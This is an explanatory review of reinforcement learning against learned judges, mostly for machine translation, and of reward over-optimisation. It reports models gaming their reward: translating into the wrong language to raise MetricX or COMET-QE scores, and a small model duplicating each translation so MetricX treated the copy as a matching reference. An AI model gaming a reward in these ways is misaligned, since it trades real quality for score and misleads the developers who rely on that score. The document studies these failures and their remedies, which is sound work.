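The padded translation scored 2.76 points more than the correct one. With β = 1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the padded translation against the correct one by e^2.76, or about 16. If the starting model wrote one padded translation for every 100 correct ones, the trained model would write about 16. With β = 10, it would write about 1.3. The penalty limits the shift, but training still favors the padded translation because the judge mistakenly scored it higher.

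Dong and colleagues explain that developers measure the divergence in this direction because it severely penalizes outputs that the starting model hardly ever produces and rules out those it could never produce. The penalty is much smaller for mistakes that the starting model already makes fairly often.

The penalty weight β varies between projects. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and Liu and colleagues used 0.01. Some recent projects omit the penalty for rule-based rewards because, according to Ackermann and colleagues, it slows training and may not improve performance. These reasons do not address whether the penalty prevents over-optimisation of a learned judge's score.

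### Training on pairs that the judge has ranked

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces sampling and scoring during training with a fixed set of pairs. For each input, the judge (or a person) marks one output as chosen and the other as rejected. The method rests on the formula for the optimal policy, which also works in reverse: given a policy, it yields the reward for which that policy would be optimal, namely β log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every output to that input. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula for choices cancels the extra term and leaves a loss that contains only the policy:

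$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}\right)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training widens the gap between the two log ratios.

A developer who pairs the highest-scoring whisky translation with the lowest-scoring one trains the policy to prefer the padded version over the correct one. DPO uses only the order of the scores within each pair. At the start of training, when π equals π₀, every pair has a loss of 0.69, so a pair scored 5.60 and 2.84 counts no more than one scored 4.59 and 4.58. Developers can drop close pairs if they trust the judge's scale enough to set a threshold.

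In the version of DPO that *DeepSeekMath* describes, the pairs come from the starting model, so they grow less representative as the policy changes. The paper also tests the effect of stale samples on a simpler method, fine-tuning on all correct answers. Answers sampled from the starting model and from the current policy worked about equally well early in training, but later the current policy's answers gave much better results. The paper does not test DPO with fresh pairs, though stale pairs seem likely to cause the same problem there.

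### Passing gradients through the judge

Reinforcement learning uses the judge's score only as a number. Yoo and Lee (2025) argue in *Improving NMT Models by Retrofitting Quality Estimators into Trainable Energy Loss*, the published version of *QE-EBM*, that this wastes information. COMET-Kiwi is a neural network, so one can compute how a small change to each word-piece of the translation would change the score, and pass that information back into the translation model.

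The loss combines ordinary training on human translations with the negative of the estimator's score s:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x,y^*)-\beta\,s(x,\hat y)$$

The cross-entropy term L_CE raises the probability of a reference y*, and ŷ is the model's own translation of a sentence that needs no reference. Here β weights the estimator's score, not the KL penalty. Choosing a word is a discrete step with no useful derivative, so Yoo and Lee use a straight-through estimator, which feeds the chosen word to COMET-Kiwi in the forward pass but treats the choice as a smooth function of the word probabilities in the backward pass. If the invented whisky rules raised the score, the gradient could raise the probability of those words in particular.

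The method has a static version, which leaves COMET-Kiwi unchanged, and a dynamic version, which keeps training COMET-Kiwi to score human translations above the translation model's own. Yoo and Lee hoped the dynamic version would stop the translation model from learning to exploit a fixed scorer.

In tests from English into German, Chinese, Bengali and Marathi, the dynamic version averaged 70.0 on COMET-Kiwi, against 67.5 for REINFORCE and 66.8 for PPO. But it also used two data-selection steps that the reinforcement-learning runs lacked, one of which removed poor human translations. Without those steps, the dynamic version scored 67.9 and the static one 67.5, both below the 68.3 from supervised training alone. In runs without the extra source sentences, the energy methods led REINFORCE by 1.2 to 1.4 points. Gradients may therefore help, but data selection accounts for much of the published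 margin.

This method has the strictest requirements for the judge. The judge must be differentiable, share a vocabulary with the policy and fit in memory alongside it, with gradients stored for both. That rules out people, test suites and language models behind an interface that returns only text.

### Why the most accurate judge need not train fastest

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the speed of training also depends on reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores across outputs that the current policy is likely to produce.

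A judge that gave the whisky translations 0.52 (correct), 0.51 (padded) and 0.50 (German) would rank them correctly, but its scores would have a variance of less than 0.0001. A policy gradient with a group-average baseline would multiply its updates by only +0.01, 0 and −0.01. COMET-QE's scores have a variance of 1.30 and would move the policy much faster, but in the wrong direction. Variances are comparable only on a common scale, so Razin and colleagues first normalised all their judges' scores.

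Their main theorem concerns the KL-penalised objective and ordinary language models. It assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Under those conditions, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\big]\right)^{-1/3}$$

when other quantities, such as β and the maximum output length, stay the same. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the judge's own score.

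Razin and colleagues also prove that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate judge under which true quality improves arbitrarily slowly, and an almost entirely inaccurate one under which it improves fast. The inaccurate judge scores one good output far above all the others, and the order of the others hardly matters. The result holds for tabular policies, which, unlike real language models, have a separate adjustable number for every possible output, and it shows only that such judges exist. Razin and colleagues stress that accurate judges are not inherently slow, and that at almost any level of accuracy some judges train well and others badly.

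They also trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO under several judges, using another reward model instead of people to define true quality. One judge kept the true order but compressed the scores to a variance of 0.11. It improved the policy much more slowly than judges that ordered only 59% to 66% of the policy's outputs correctly but had variances from 0.31 to 0.63. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the less accurate judges beat direct training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26. Longer training reversed this advantage, because true quality levelled off sooner under the less accurate judges and in some cases fell.

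After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of judges, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so the exact values mean little. Accuracy still matters, as a test with public reward models showed. Training on the one with the highest variance raised its score the most for every starting model, but it was inaccurate and true quality did not rise accordingly. Which judge worked best also depended on the model being trained, so a single leaderboard of reward models cannot identify the best judge for every model.

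How much closely spaced scores matter depends on the optimisation method. In best-of-n selection, a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal, however close its scores are. GRPO would turn scores of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 into advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, which undoes the compression within that group. Razin and colleagues nevertheless report that their conclusions carry over to GRPO in practice.

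### Correct-or-incorrect rewards and graded scores

A reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 for anything else would fix the whisky example. The advantages become +1.41 for the correct translation and −0.71 for each faulty one. More generally, if a share p of the group is correct, GRPO's advantages are, as *SPPO* (2026) derives:

$$A_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{incorrect}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

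One correct answer out of eight receives +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. With four out of eight, the values are +1 and −1.

If all eight outputs are right or all eight are wrong, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, according to *SCOPE-RL* (2026), so the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. *ExTra* (2026) proves that only the KL penalty remains, if the developers use one. If each of G outputs is independently correct with probability p, the chance that all are right or all are wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G. When the policy succeeds one time in ten, this chance is 43% for groups of eight but only 0.1% for groups of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used.

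Reward variance explains the same problem. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, a correct-or-incorrect reward has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 0.01 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that RLOO in effect weights each prompt by p(1 − p), and GRPO by its square root. Both therefore learn little from prompts the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves, so a weak policy can learn very slowly even when the checker is perfectly accurate.

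In practice, a binary reward can leave many groups without a learning signal. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that all eight responses scored zero in 18% of groups under such a reward. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a pass-or-fail rubric rewarded only 21 of 6,000 answers and gave zero to some that met around 90% of the criteria. With groups of six, at most 21 in 1,000 groups could provide a learning signal. Graded versions of the reward gave a non-zero score to 62% of answers.

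Graded scores can also come from comparing outputs with a reference answer. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a question-answering run in which the reward required an exact match with the reference. With groups of four outputs, none earned the reward in several hundred steps. The team then scored outputs by the words they shared with the same reference, and the average reward reached 0.23 by step 5.

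A learned estimator almost never gives two outputs the same score, so nearly every group produces an update, even when all its outputs are equally good or equally bad. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, a binary checker scores them equally and the policy doesn't change. A learned estimator can still provide a useful signal if one answer is closer to being right and receives a higher score. But if the score differences are arbitrary, GRPO's normalization scales them up to the same size as meaningful ones and trains the policy on them.

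*DeepSeekMath* offers some evidence for grading. On two mathematics benchmarks, GRPO with a learned reward model did better than fine-tuning on the current policy's correct answers, weighted equally. The team credits the graded updates. But GRPO also penalised wrong answers, which the fine-tuning did not, so the comparison does not separate the two effects.

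## What happens when a model is trained on estimated quality?

Training on estimated quality can improve a model in ways that human readers notice, but it can also ruin the model while its estimated score keeps rising. Many of the measures that could distinguish these outcomes are closely related to the judge that produces the score.

### Summaries trained without references

An early success came in summarisation, where systems at the time often used ROUGE as their reward. ROUGE counts how many word sequences from a reference summary appear in the model's summary. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) checked this reward against human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, with five crowd workers rating each summary. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it ranked in the top two of the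 five summaries of its article. Only about 40% of the summaries that were good according to ROUGE met this standard.

They then trained a reward model on the same ratings. The model uses BERT, a language model, to turn the article and the summary into vectors, and a small neural network then scores the pair. On summaries held back from training, its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, compared with 0.26 to 0.29 for versions of ROUGE. It was still rather inaccurate, since only 56% of the summaries it picked out as good were actually good.

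To test it as a reward, Böhm and colleagues used it to train the sentence selector in an existing system, which selects sentences from an article and rephrases them. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, fell from 40.9 to 39.2, but human readers rated the new summaries higher. Three readers rated summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3, and the new summaries averaged 2.20, compared with 1.75 for the old ones. The new summary had the higher rating for 75% of the articles and the old one for 15%.

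The sample is small, and the new version still used the human-written summary to limit length. It stopped adding sentences once its own summary was 1.2 times as long, a limit meant to match the original system's usual length. The rephrasing step, which the new reward did not train, also still made errors. One article reported that the boxer Pacquiao had promised to be on time, but the summary attributed the promise to his opponent, Mayweather.

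In a second test, readers gave a system trained on the learned reward a score of 2.52, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two rival systems. But it used a different training algorithm from theirs and a hand-set bonus for choosing an article's opening sentences, so the result is weaker evidence about the reward itself.

### Twelve experiments in translation

He et al. tested quality estimation as a reward for translation in twelve settings, combining three estimators with two models and two groups of languages. Two of the estimators were versions of COMET-QE, one trained on direct assessments and the other trained further on MQM annotations. The third, UniTE-MUP, can score translations with or without a reference. The models were Llama-2-7B, a general language model, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a smaller model built to translate between 200 languages. The high-resource group paired English with German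 and Chinese, and the low-resource group paired Ukrainian with English and Czech. Each model translated every pair in both directions.

He and colleagues first trained every model on existing translations, using 2 million pairs for the high-resource group and 200,000 for the low-resource group. They then trained each model on source sentences alone with RAFT, which keeps the highest-scoring of several candidate translations. They measured the results with two reference-based metrics, COMET, which is related to COMET-QE, and BLEURT, a separate model that was their main metric.

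Scores improved in most settings. Llama-2-7B's BLEURT score in the low-resource group rose from 58.6 to 69.6 after training with the direct-assessment version of COMET-QE. But NLLB collapsed when trained on the same languages with the same estimator. The table shows NLLB's scores before RAFT, after plain RAFT, and after RAFT with a penalty for certain errors.

| Direction | BLEURT: before | Plain RAFT | With penalty | COMET: before | Plain RAFT | With penalty |
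|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 | 83.1 | 85.2 | 84.5 |
| Ukrainian–English | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 | 71.1 | 64.7 | 77.7 |
| Ukrainian–Czech | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 70.5 | 83.1 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 | 57.3 | 73.8 | 72.0 |
| Average | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 | 71.2 | 73.6 | 79.3 |

Plain RAFT lowered the average BLEURT score by 18 points but raised the average COMET score by 2.4, so a developer who tracked only average COMET would have thought the model had improved slightly. The two metrics differed most on Czech to Ukrainian, where COMET rose by 16.5 points and BLEURT fell by 13.3. He and colleagues read the outputs and found many in the wrong language. They suspect that COMET, although it uses a reference, shares COMET-QE's weakness in detecting such errors.

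One model learned all four translation directions together. Its English–Ukrainian translations improved on both metrics, but the other three directions got much worse. Selecting the checkpoint that performed best on separate development data did not prevent the decline.

### How rare errors take over

He et al. sorted the faulty translations into two main groups. Length errors are translations that are far too long or too short, including repetitive ones. Wrong-language errors include translations into a third language and copies of the source text. Both kinds were rare in the early and middle phases of training but could surge later.

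A simple calculation shows why the surge comes late. Suppose that a share p of RAFT's candidates, eight per sentence, is in the wrong language, and that the estimator always scores these above the correct ones. The winner is then in the wrong language whenever at least one candidate is, so the share among the winners is

$$p' = 1-(1-p)^8$$

Suppose also that after each round the model makes the error as often as it appeared in that round's training examples. If one candidate in 1,000 is in the wrong language at the start, the share of wrong-language outputs grows to 0.8% after the first round, then to 6%, 40% and 98% after the next three. For the first two rounds, the error would hardly affect an average quality score. The error spreads more slowly in real training, because one round of fine-tuning changes the model only a little and the estimator doesn't favour every faulty output.

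With the direct-assessment version of COMET-QE, the reward rose while BLEURT fell in three of the four combinations of model and language group. BLEURT declined from the start in one of the three and rose before falling in the other two, where stopping early could have saved a reasonably good model. The other two estimators also led to over-optimisation.

### Penalising the errors that rules can detect

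The remedy was a rule that subtracts a penalty P from the score of any translation with an implausible length or in the wrong language:

$$r^+(x,y)=\begin{cases} r(x,y)-P & \text{if } |y|/|x| \notin [L,U] \text{ or } \mathrm{lang}(y)\neq \text{target}\\ r(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here |y|/|x| is the ratio of the translation's length to the source's, L and U are the lowest and highest acceptable ratios, and lang(y) is the language that an automatic identifier assigns to the translation. The penalty P was infinite. For NLLB in the low-resource group, it turned the 18-point loss on BLEURT into a gain of about 6.5 points. Plain RAFT had already worked for Llama-2-7B with the same languages and estimator, and there the penalty made almost no difference (69.5 against 69.6).

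With the penalty, the estimator's score usually rose more slowly than without it. In one setting the score fell while BLEURT improved, so the reward curve can mislead whether it rises or falls. The rules don't catch hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in the source, and automatic language identification is unreliable for languages with very little text.

With the MQM-trained estimator and the penalty, NLLB's average BLEURT in the high-resource group rose from 61.2 to 69.4, but all of that gain came from translation into English. German–English rose from 52.5 to 71.8 and Chinese–English from 48.4 to 62.9, while scores in the opposite directions fell by 0.4 and 0.7. He and colleagues think that training concentrated on the directions where the reward could rise fastest. NLLB had also started from an unusually low level in those directions. Llama-2-7B scored 70.5 and 62.3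 into English before any reinforcement learning, so much of NLLB's improvement was catching up.

### What translators thought, and how much data it took

Professional translators compared the penalised version of Llama-2-7B with the version that had only learned from existing translations. They judged the penalised version better or equally good in 92.5% of cases from English into Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese into English. Training therefore seldom made a translation worse, but how often it made one better is unknown because these figures include ties. From English into Chinese, BLEURT had changed by less than a point, so many of those cases were probably ties. The translators did not compare outputs in Ukrainian or Czech, where the metrics had changed most.

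He et al. also tested whether training on more translated text would work as well. They continued ordinary training of Llama-2-7B on up to 3 million further sentence pairs in the low-resource languages, after removing pairs with length or language errors. Adding more pairs did not consistently help. RAFT with the penalty did much better using about 10,000 source sentences and no reference translations.

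The ratio of 300 to 1 somewhat overstates the advantage of quality estimation. The extra pairs came from an automatically collected corpus, and He and colleagues suggest that the poor quality of those pairs explains the result. The count of 10,000 also leaves out the many human ratings used to train the estimator. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a good estimator can improve a model more than a large amount of noisy translated text.

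They think the training was efficient because the model could already produce good translations and only had to learn to do so more often. *DeepSeekMath* reached a similar conclusion about mathematics. Two further tests fit this explanation. Larger versions of NLLB gained more from the training than smaller ones, and a 600-million-parameter model with the same architecture but no pretraining did not benefit, even though it had first learned from 80 million sentence pairs.

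### A stronger estimator with the same faults

By 2026, much better estimators were available. Liu and colleagues used MetricX-24, which scores translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect), and found that it still overrated text in the wrong language. For a French sentence to be translated into German, it gave a French paraphrase −0.37 and an Italian translation −0.35. An English paraphrase submitted as a Chinese translation scored −0.66. They also report that repeating the source word for word earns a perfect score.

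LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a language model that supports more than 100 languages, was trained with GRPO using MetricX as the only reward. The share of its translations in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%. Training a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, exposed a different fault. MetricX receives any reference in the same text input as the translation. The small model learned to write every translation twice, so MetricX treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first perfectly.

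The system that Liu and colleagues built in response, WALAR, combines three signals:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the translation is in the wrong language}\\ r_{\text{qe}}(x,y)+20\,r_{\text{wa}}(x,y') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first signal is a language check. The second, r_qe, is the MetricX score itself. The third, r_wa, comes from a word aligner. (The symbol y′ stands for the translation after the removal of passages in another language.) If the source has m words, the translation has n, and the aligner finds a pairs, then

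$$r_{\text{wa}}=\frac{2a}{m+n}$$

Suppose a source and its translation each have 20 words and the aligner finds 16 pairs. The alignment score is 32/40, or 0.8, which adds 16 points to the reward. If the model pads the translation to 32 words without adding any pairs, the alignment score falls to 32/52, or about 0.62, and the bonus drops to 12.3 points. Leaving out source content also lowers the bonus, because it removes pairs.

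The word aligner gives high scores to words copied from the source, which encouraged the model to mix languages. The language identifier often missed these mixtures, so Liu and colleagues added a second detector that finds and masks the foreign passages first.

The next table shows what each component contributed when LLaMAX was trained with it. The last column gives spBLEU, a version of BLEU that compares word-pieces with those of a reference, so it also works for languages written without spaces.

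| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | Average spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 17.3 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 2.4 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.0 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 19.5 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62 | – |

With the language check alone, the model wrote in the right language, but its spBLEU score showed that it shared less wording with the references than before training. Liu and colleagues also used xCOMET, a learned metric, on which this version scored 71.9, slightly higher than the full system's 71.3. The xCOMET score didn't reflect the loss of shared wording, even though it was computed with references.

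The choice of 20 as the weight for word alignment involved the same conflict. On development data, raising the weight from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.9 to 19.7 but slightly lowered the MetricX and xCOMET scores. Liu and colleagues followed spBLEU, partly because training on a neural metric can inflate the scores of other neural metrics. But rewarding word alignment may inflate spBLEU too, since a translation that follows the source word by word can be closer to a literal reference. Their case for a real improvement therefore also depends on other evidence.

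### What WALAR gained

Liu and colleagues tested WALAR in 1,414 directions, translating into and out of English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili. After training with WALAR, LLaMAX's average spBLEU rose by 2.2 points and its xCOMET score by 6.4. Its average score from Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model that rated the translations against references on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 57.3 to 67.0. All the learned judges gave their lowest score to translations in the wrong language, so these gains partly reflect fewer language errors. LLaMAX also improved at translating into languages that were not target languages in its WALAR training.

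Two other models gained less. Qwen3-8B rose from 13.8 to 14.3 on spBLEU, but its translations into English got slightly worse. TranslateGemma-4B rose from 16.0 to 17.0, although the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* describes earlier training that already used MetricX as one of several rewards. All three models still scored below NLLB-200-1.3B on spBLEU. This older and much smaller translation model scored 24.3 without WALAR, though on xCOMET it was level with the trained LLaMAX.

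As a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations per sentence from LLaMAX and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest WALAR reward. This produced 70% of the spBLEU gain from full reinforcement learning but only 36% of the xCOMET gain. Reinforcement learning therefore added a larger share of the gain on xCOMET, which resembles its reward more closely than spBLEU does.

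Native speakers compared translations from the original LLaMAX and the WALAR-trained version, shown in random order, and preferred the trained version more often in both directions tested. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred the trained version in 42% of cases and the original in 24%, and called the rest equal. From English into Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. These results are better evidence of improvement than the percentages from He and colleagues because they separate wins from ties, but they cover only two of the 1,414 directions.

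WALAR needs no translated text for its updates, but it did use references to choose which directions to train on, keeping those where the starting model's spBLEU was between 1 and 20. Training without this selection lowered the final average only from 19.5 to 19.2, so the method does not depend on it.

### Gains on measures outside the reward

In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) applied GRPO to NLLB models with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Their reward was the average of scores from COMET-Kiwi and LaBSE. LaBSE places sentences from different languages in a shared vector space, where the distance between a source and its translation indicates how close they are in meaning. They included LaBSE to discourage fluent but unfaithful translations. On about 5,000 translations, the two scores correlated at only 0.53,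 so each contributed information that the other lacked.

The models were trained on roughly 1,000 English sentences and tested on translation into 13 languages. The main measure was chrF++, which counts the characters and words that a translation shares with a reference and is independent of both reward models. Scores improved for all 13 languages at both model sizes. The gains ranged from 0.1 points for Arabic to 5.0 for Traditional Chinese, and were generally largest where the starting model was weakest. Some of the gain in Chinese may come from using the correct script rather than conveying the meaning better, since NLLB is known to confuse Traditional with Simplified Chinese. In a small human study on four languages, readers noticed only the large gains.

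Garcia-Estrada and colleagues also trained the models on human translations of the same sentences. After one pass through the data, this worked about as well as GRPO. After three passes, training on human translations was better on average, although GRPO was still better on Basque and roughly equal on Czech, Polish, Bengali and Belarusian. Human translations improved Arabic by 1.3 points, compared with 0.1 for GRPO. References are therefore still useful, but developers who lack them for a poorly served language can still make progress.

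Yoruba shows the limits of this approach. COMET-Kiwi was worse than LaBSE at ranking Yoruba translations even before training. Training raised the larger model's chrF++ score by only 0.12 and lowered its score on the 2022 version of COMET, which Garcia-Estrada and colleagues read as a sign of reward hacking. They describe that version of COMET as fully independent of the reward, which is doubtful given He and colleagues' experience with COMET and COMET-QE. A rise in its score would therefore be weaker evidence of improvement than a rise in chrF++.

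*Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* shows how much the apparent benefit of training can depend on the metric used to measure it. In one experiment, T5-Large, a general text model, trained on English–German data with COMET-QE as the reward. On the full, noisy dataset, COMET rose from 84.4 to 85.6, while BLEU fell from 35.0 to 34.2 and BLEURT barely changed. On a subset of 500,000 high-quality pairs, also selected using COMET-QE, BLEU rose by 0.5 points and COMET by 1.2, but BLEURT stayed at 75.9. Training on COMET-QE produced a higher BLEU score than training on BLEU itself (36.0 against 35.6), so optimising a metric directly is not always the best way to raise it.

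For English–French, most of the improvement could be achieved by filtering the training data. Reinforcement learning on the full dataset raised BLEU from 31.5 to 35.5. Ordinary training on a filtered subset reached 35.6, and combining filtering with reinforcement learning reached 36.3.

The same paper used COMET-QE to choose the best of 100 English–German candidates instead of training on its scores. This raised the COMET-QE score from 42.0 to 53.8, by far the largest gain in the experiment, compared with 44.7 after reinforcement learning. But BLEU fell from 35.5 to 31.5, and BLEURT again stayed at 75.9.

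Similar caution applies to *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026). It reports scores for successive versions of a translation model called MiLMMT-46, using xCOMET and COMET-Kiwi, two learned estimators, with no references or human readers involved. From version 0.1 to version 1.0, the 12-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 4.2 points on xCOMET and 3.2 on COMET-Kiwi when translating from English into Spanish, Persian, Indonesian, Khmer, Korean and Romanian. It scored higher than Google Translate, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on both metrics in all six languages. Human readers still need to confirm the lead over GPT-5, because TranslateGemma's MetricX score also improved from English into German, and professional translators found no gain there.

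## Why does true quality fall while the score keeps rising?

The translation models drifted into the wrong language because training exploited a flaw in one particular estimator. Any judge that makes mistakes creates a similar risk.

### How selecting for scores selects for errors

Suppose outputs have a true quality of 1, 2 or 3, the judge's score is that quality plus an error of −1, 0 or +1, and all nine combinations are equally common. The errors average zero, so the judge is not biased. If we keep the three outputs with the highest scores, those scores are 4, 3 and 3, and the true qualities are 3, 3 and 2. Both averages were 2 before the selection. The average score rises to 3.33, but average quality rises only to 2.67. Half of the apparent gain is error, because an output is more likely to reach the top when the judge overrates it.

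Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula for this selection effect. If quality q and error e are independent, both follow normal distributions and the errors average zero, the expected quality of an output with score r is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = \bar{q} + (r-\bar{r})\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

where the bars mark averages over all outputs. If the error varies as much as quality does, half of any rise in the score is real. If its variance is a quarter as large, 80% is real. In both cases quality still rises whenever the score does. The selection effect therefore explains why a score exaggerates an improvement, but under these conditions it cannot make the model worse.

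True quality falls only if the judge makes a different kind of error, such as greatly overrating a group of bad outputs. In the next table, ordinary outputs have quality and error that each average 0 and have a variance of 1. The last two columns add a flaw in which one output in 1,000 has a quality of −3 but a score of 10. Each row shows the average result of sampling several outputs and keeping the one with the highest score.

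| Outputs sampled | Score, no flaw | Quality, no flaw | Score, with flaw | Quality, with flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | −1.1 |

With 16 samples, the flaw makes almost no difference. With 1,000, the selected output's score is three times as high, but the output is on average worse than one picked at random.

### Measuring the decline

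Measuring this decline in real models would require human ratings at many points during training, and collecting enough of them is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project, and treated its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, and recorded the gold score along the way.

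The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The starting policy has a gold score of 0. The coefficient a describes the initial improvement, and b describes how quickly the improvement wears off. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of samples.

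Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the peak. The table shows the results for a = 1 and b = 0.5.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/2b = 1 | e^(a/b − 1) = 2.7 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 1 | 7.4 |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/4b = 0.5 | b·e^(a/b − 1) = 1.4 |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | a/b = 2 | e^(a/b) = 7.4 |

With these coefficients, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at about six samples and falls back to its starting value by about 147. The table compares only the shapes of the curves and can't show which method is better, because each method has its own fitted coefficients. In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. When the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much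 more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. The same KL divergence therefore represents different amounts of optimisation under different methods.

Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fit the data, so the fit alone is weak evidence. But they chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the gold score for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

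The gold model can also rank a worse answer above the right one, an error that the averages hide. One riddle in the experiment asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The policy's best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the gold model used to train it, but not any further gap between the gold model and human judgment.

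### Larger judges, more data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a slower decline. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every proxy size, while b fell steadily as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked higher and further out. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the b term to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. A proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. On this reading, a larger proxy learns fewer such false rules, or weaker ones.

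More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. The team also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that error through size or data.

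A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. Only two sizes were compared, so much larger policies might behave differently.

Developers add a KL penalty partly to prevent over-optimisation, but in these runs the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty. A stronger penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, so developers could get the same gold score by ending training at that point. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that these results about the penalty may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

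### What later experiments confirm and revise

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO avoids the problem by using ranked pairs and no separate reward model. They also tested two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL constraint. As a proxy for true quality, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

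Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose constraints, the models often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which compares only the outputs in the pairs, so training can move probability to outputs that nobody has judged.

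The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form they found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall therefore seem more general than either exact formula.

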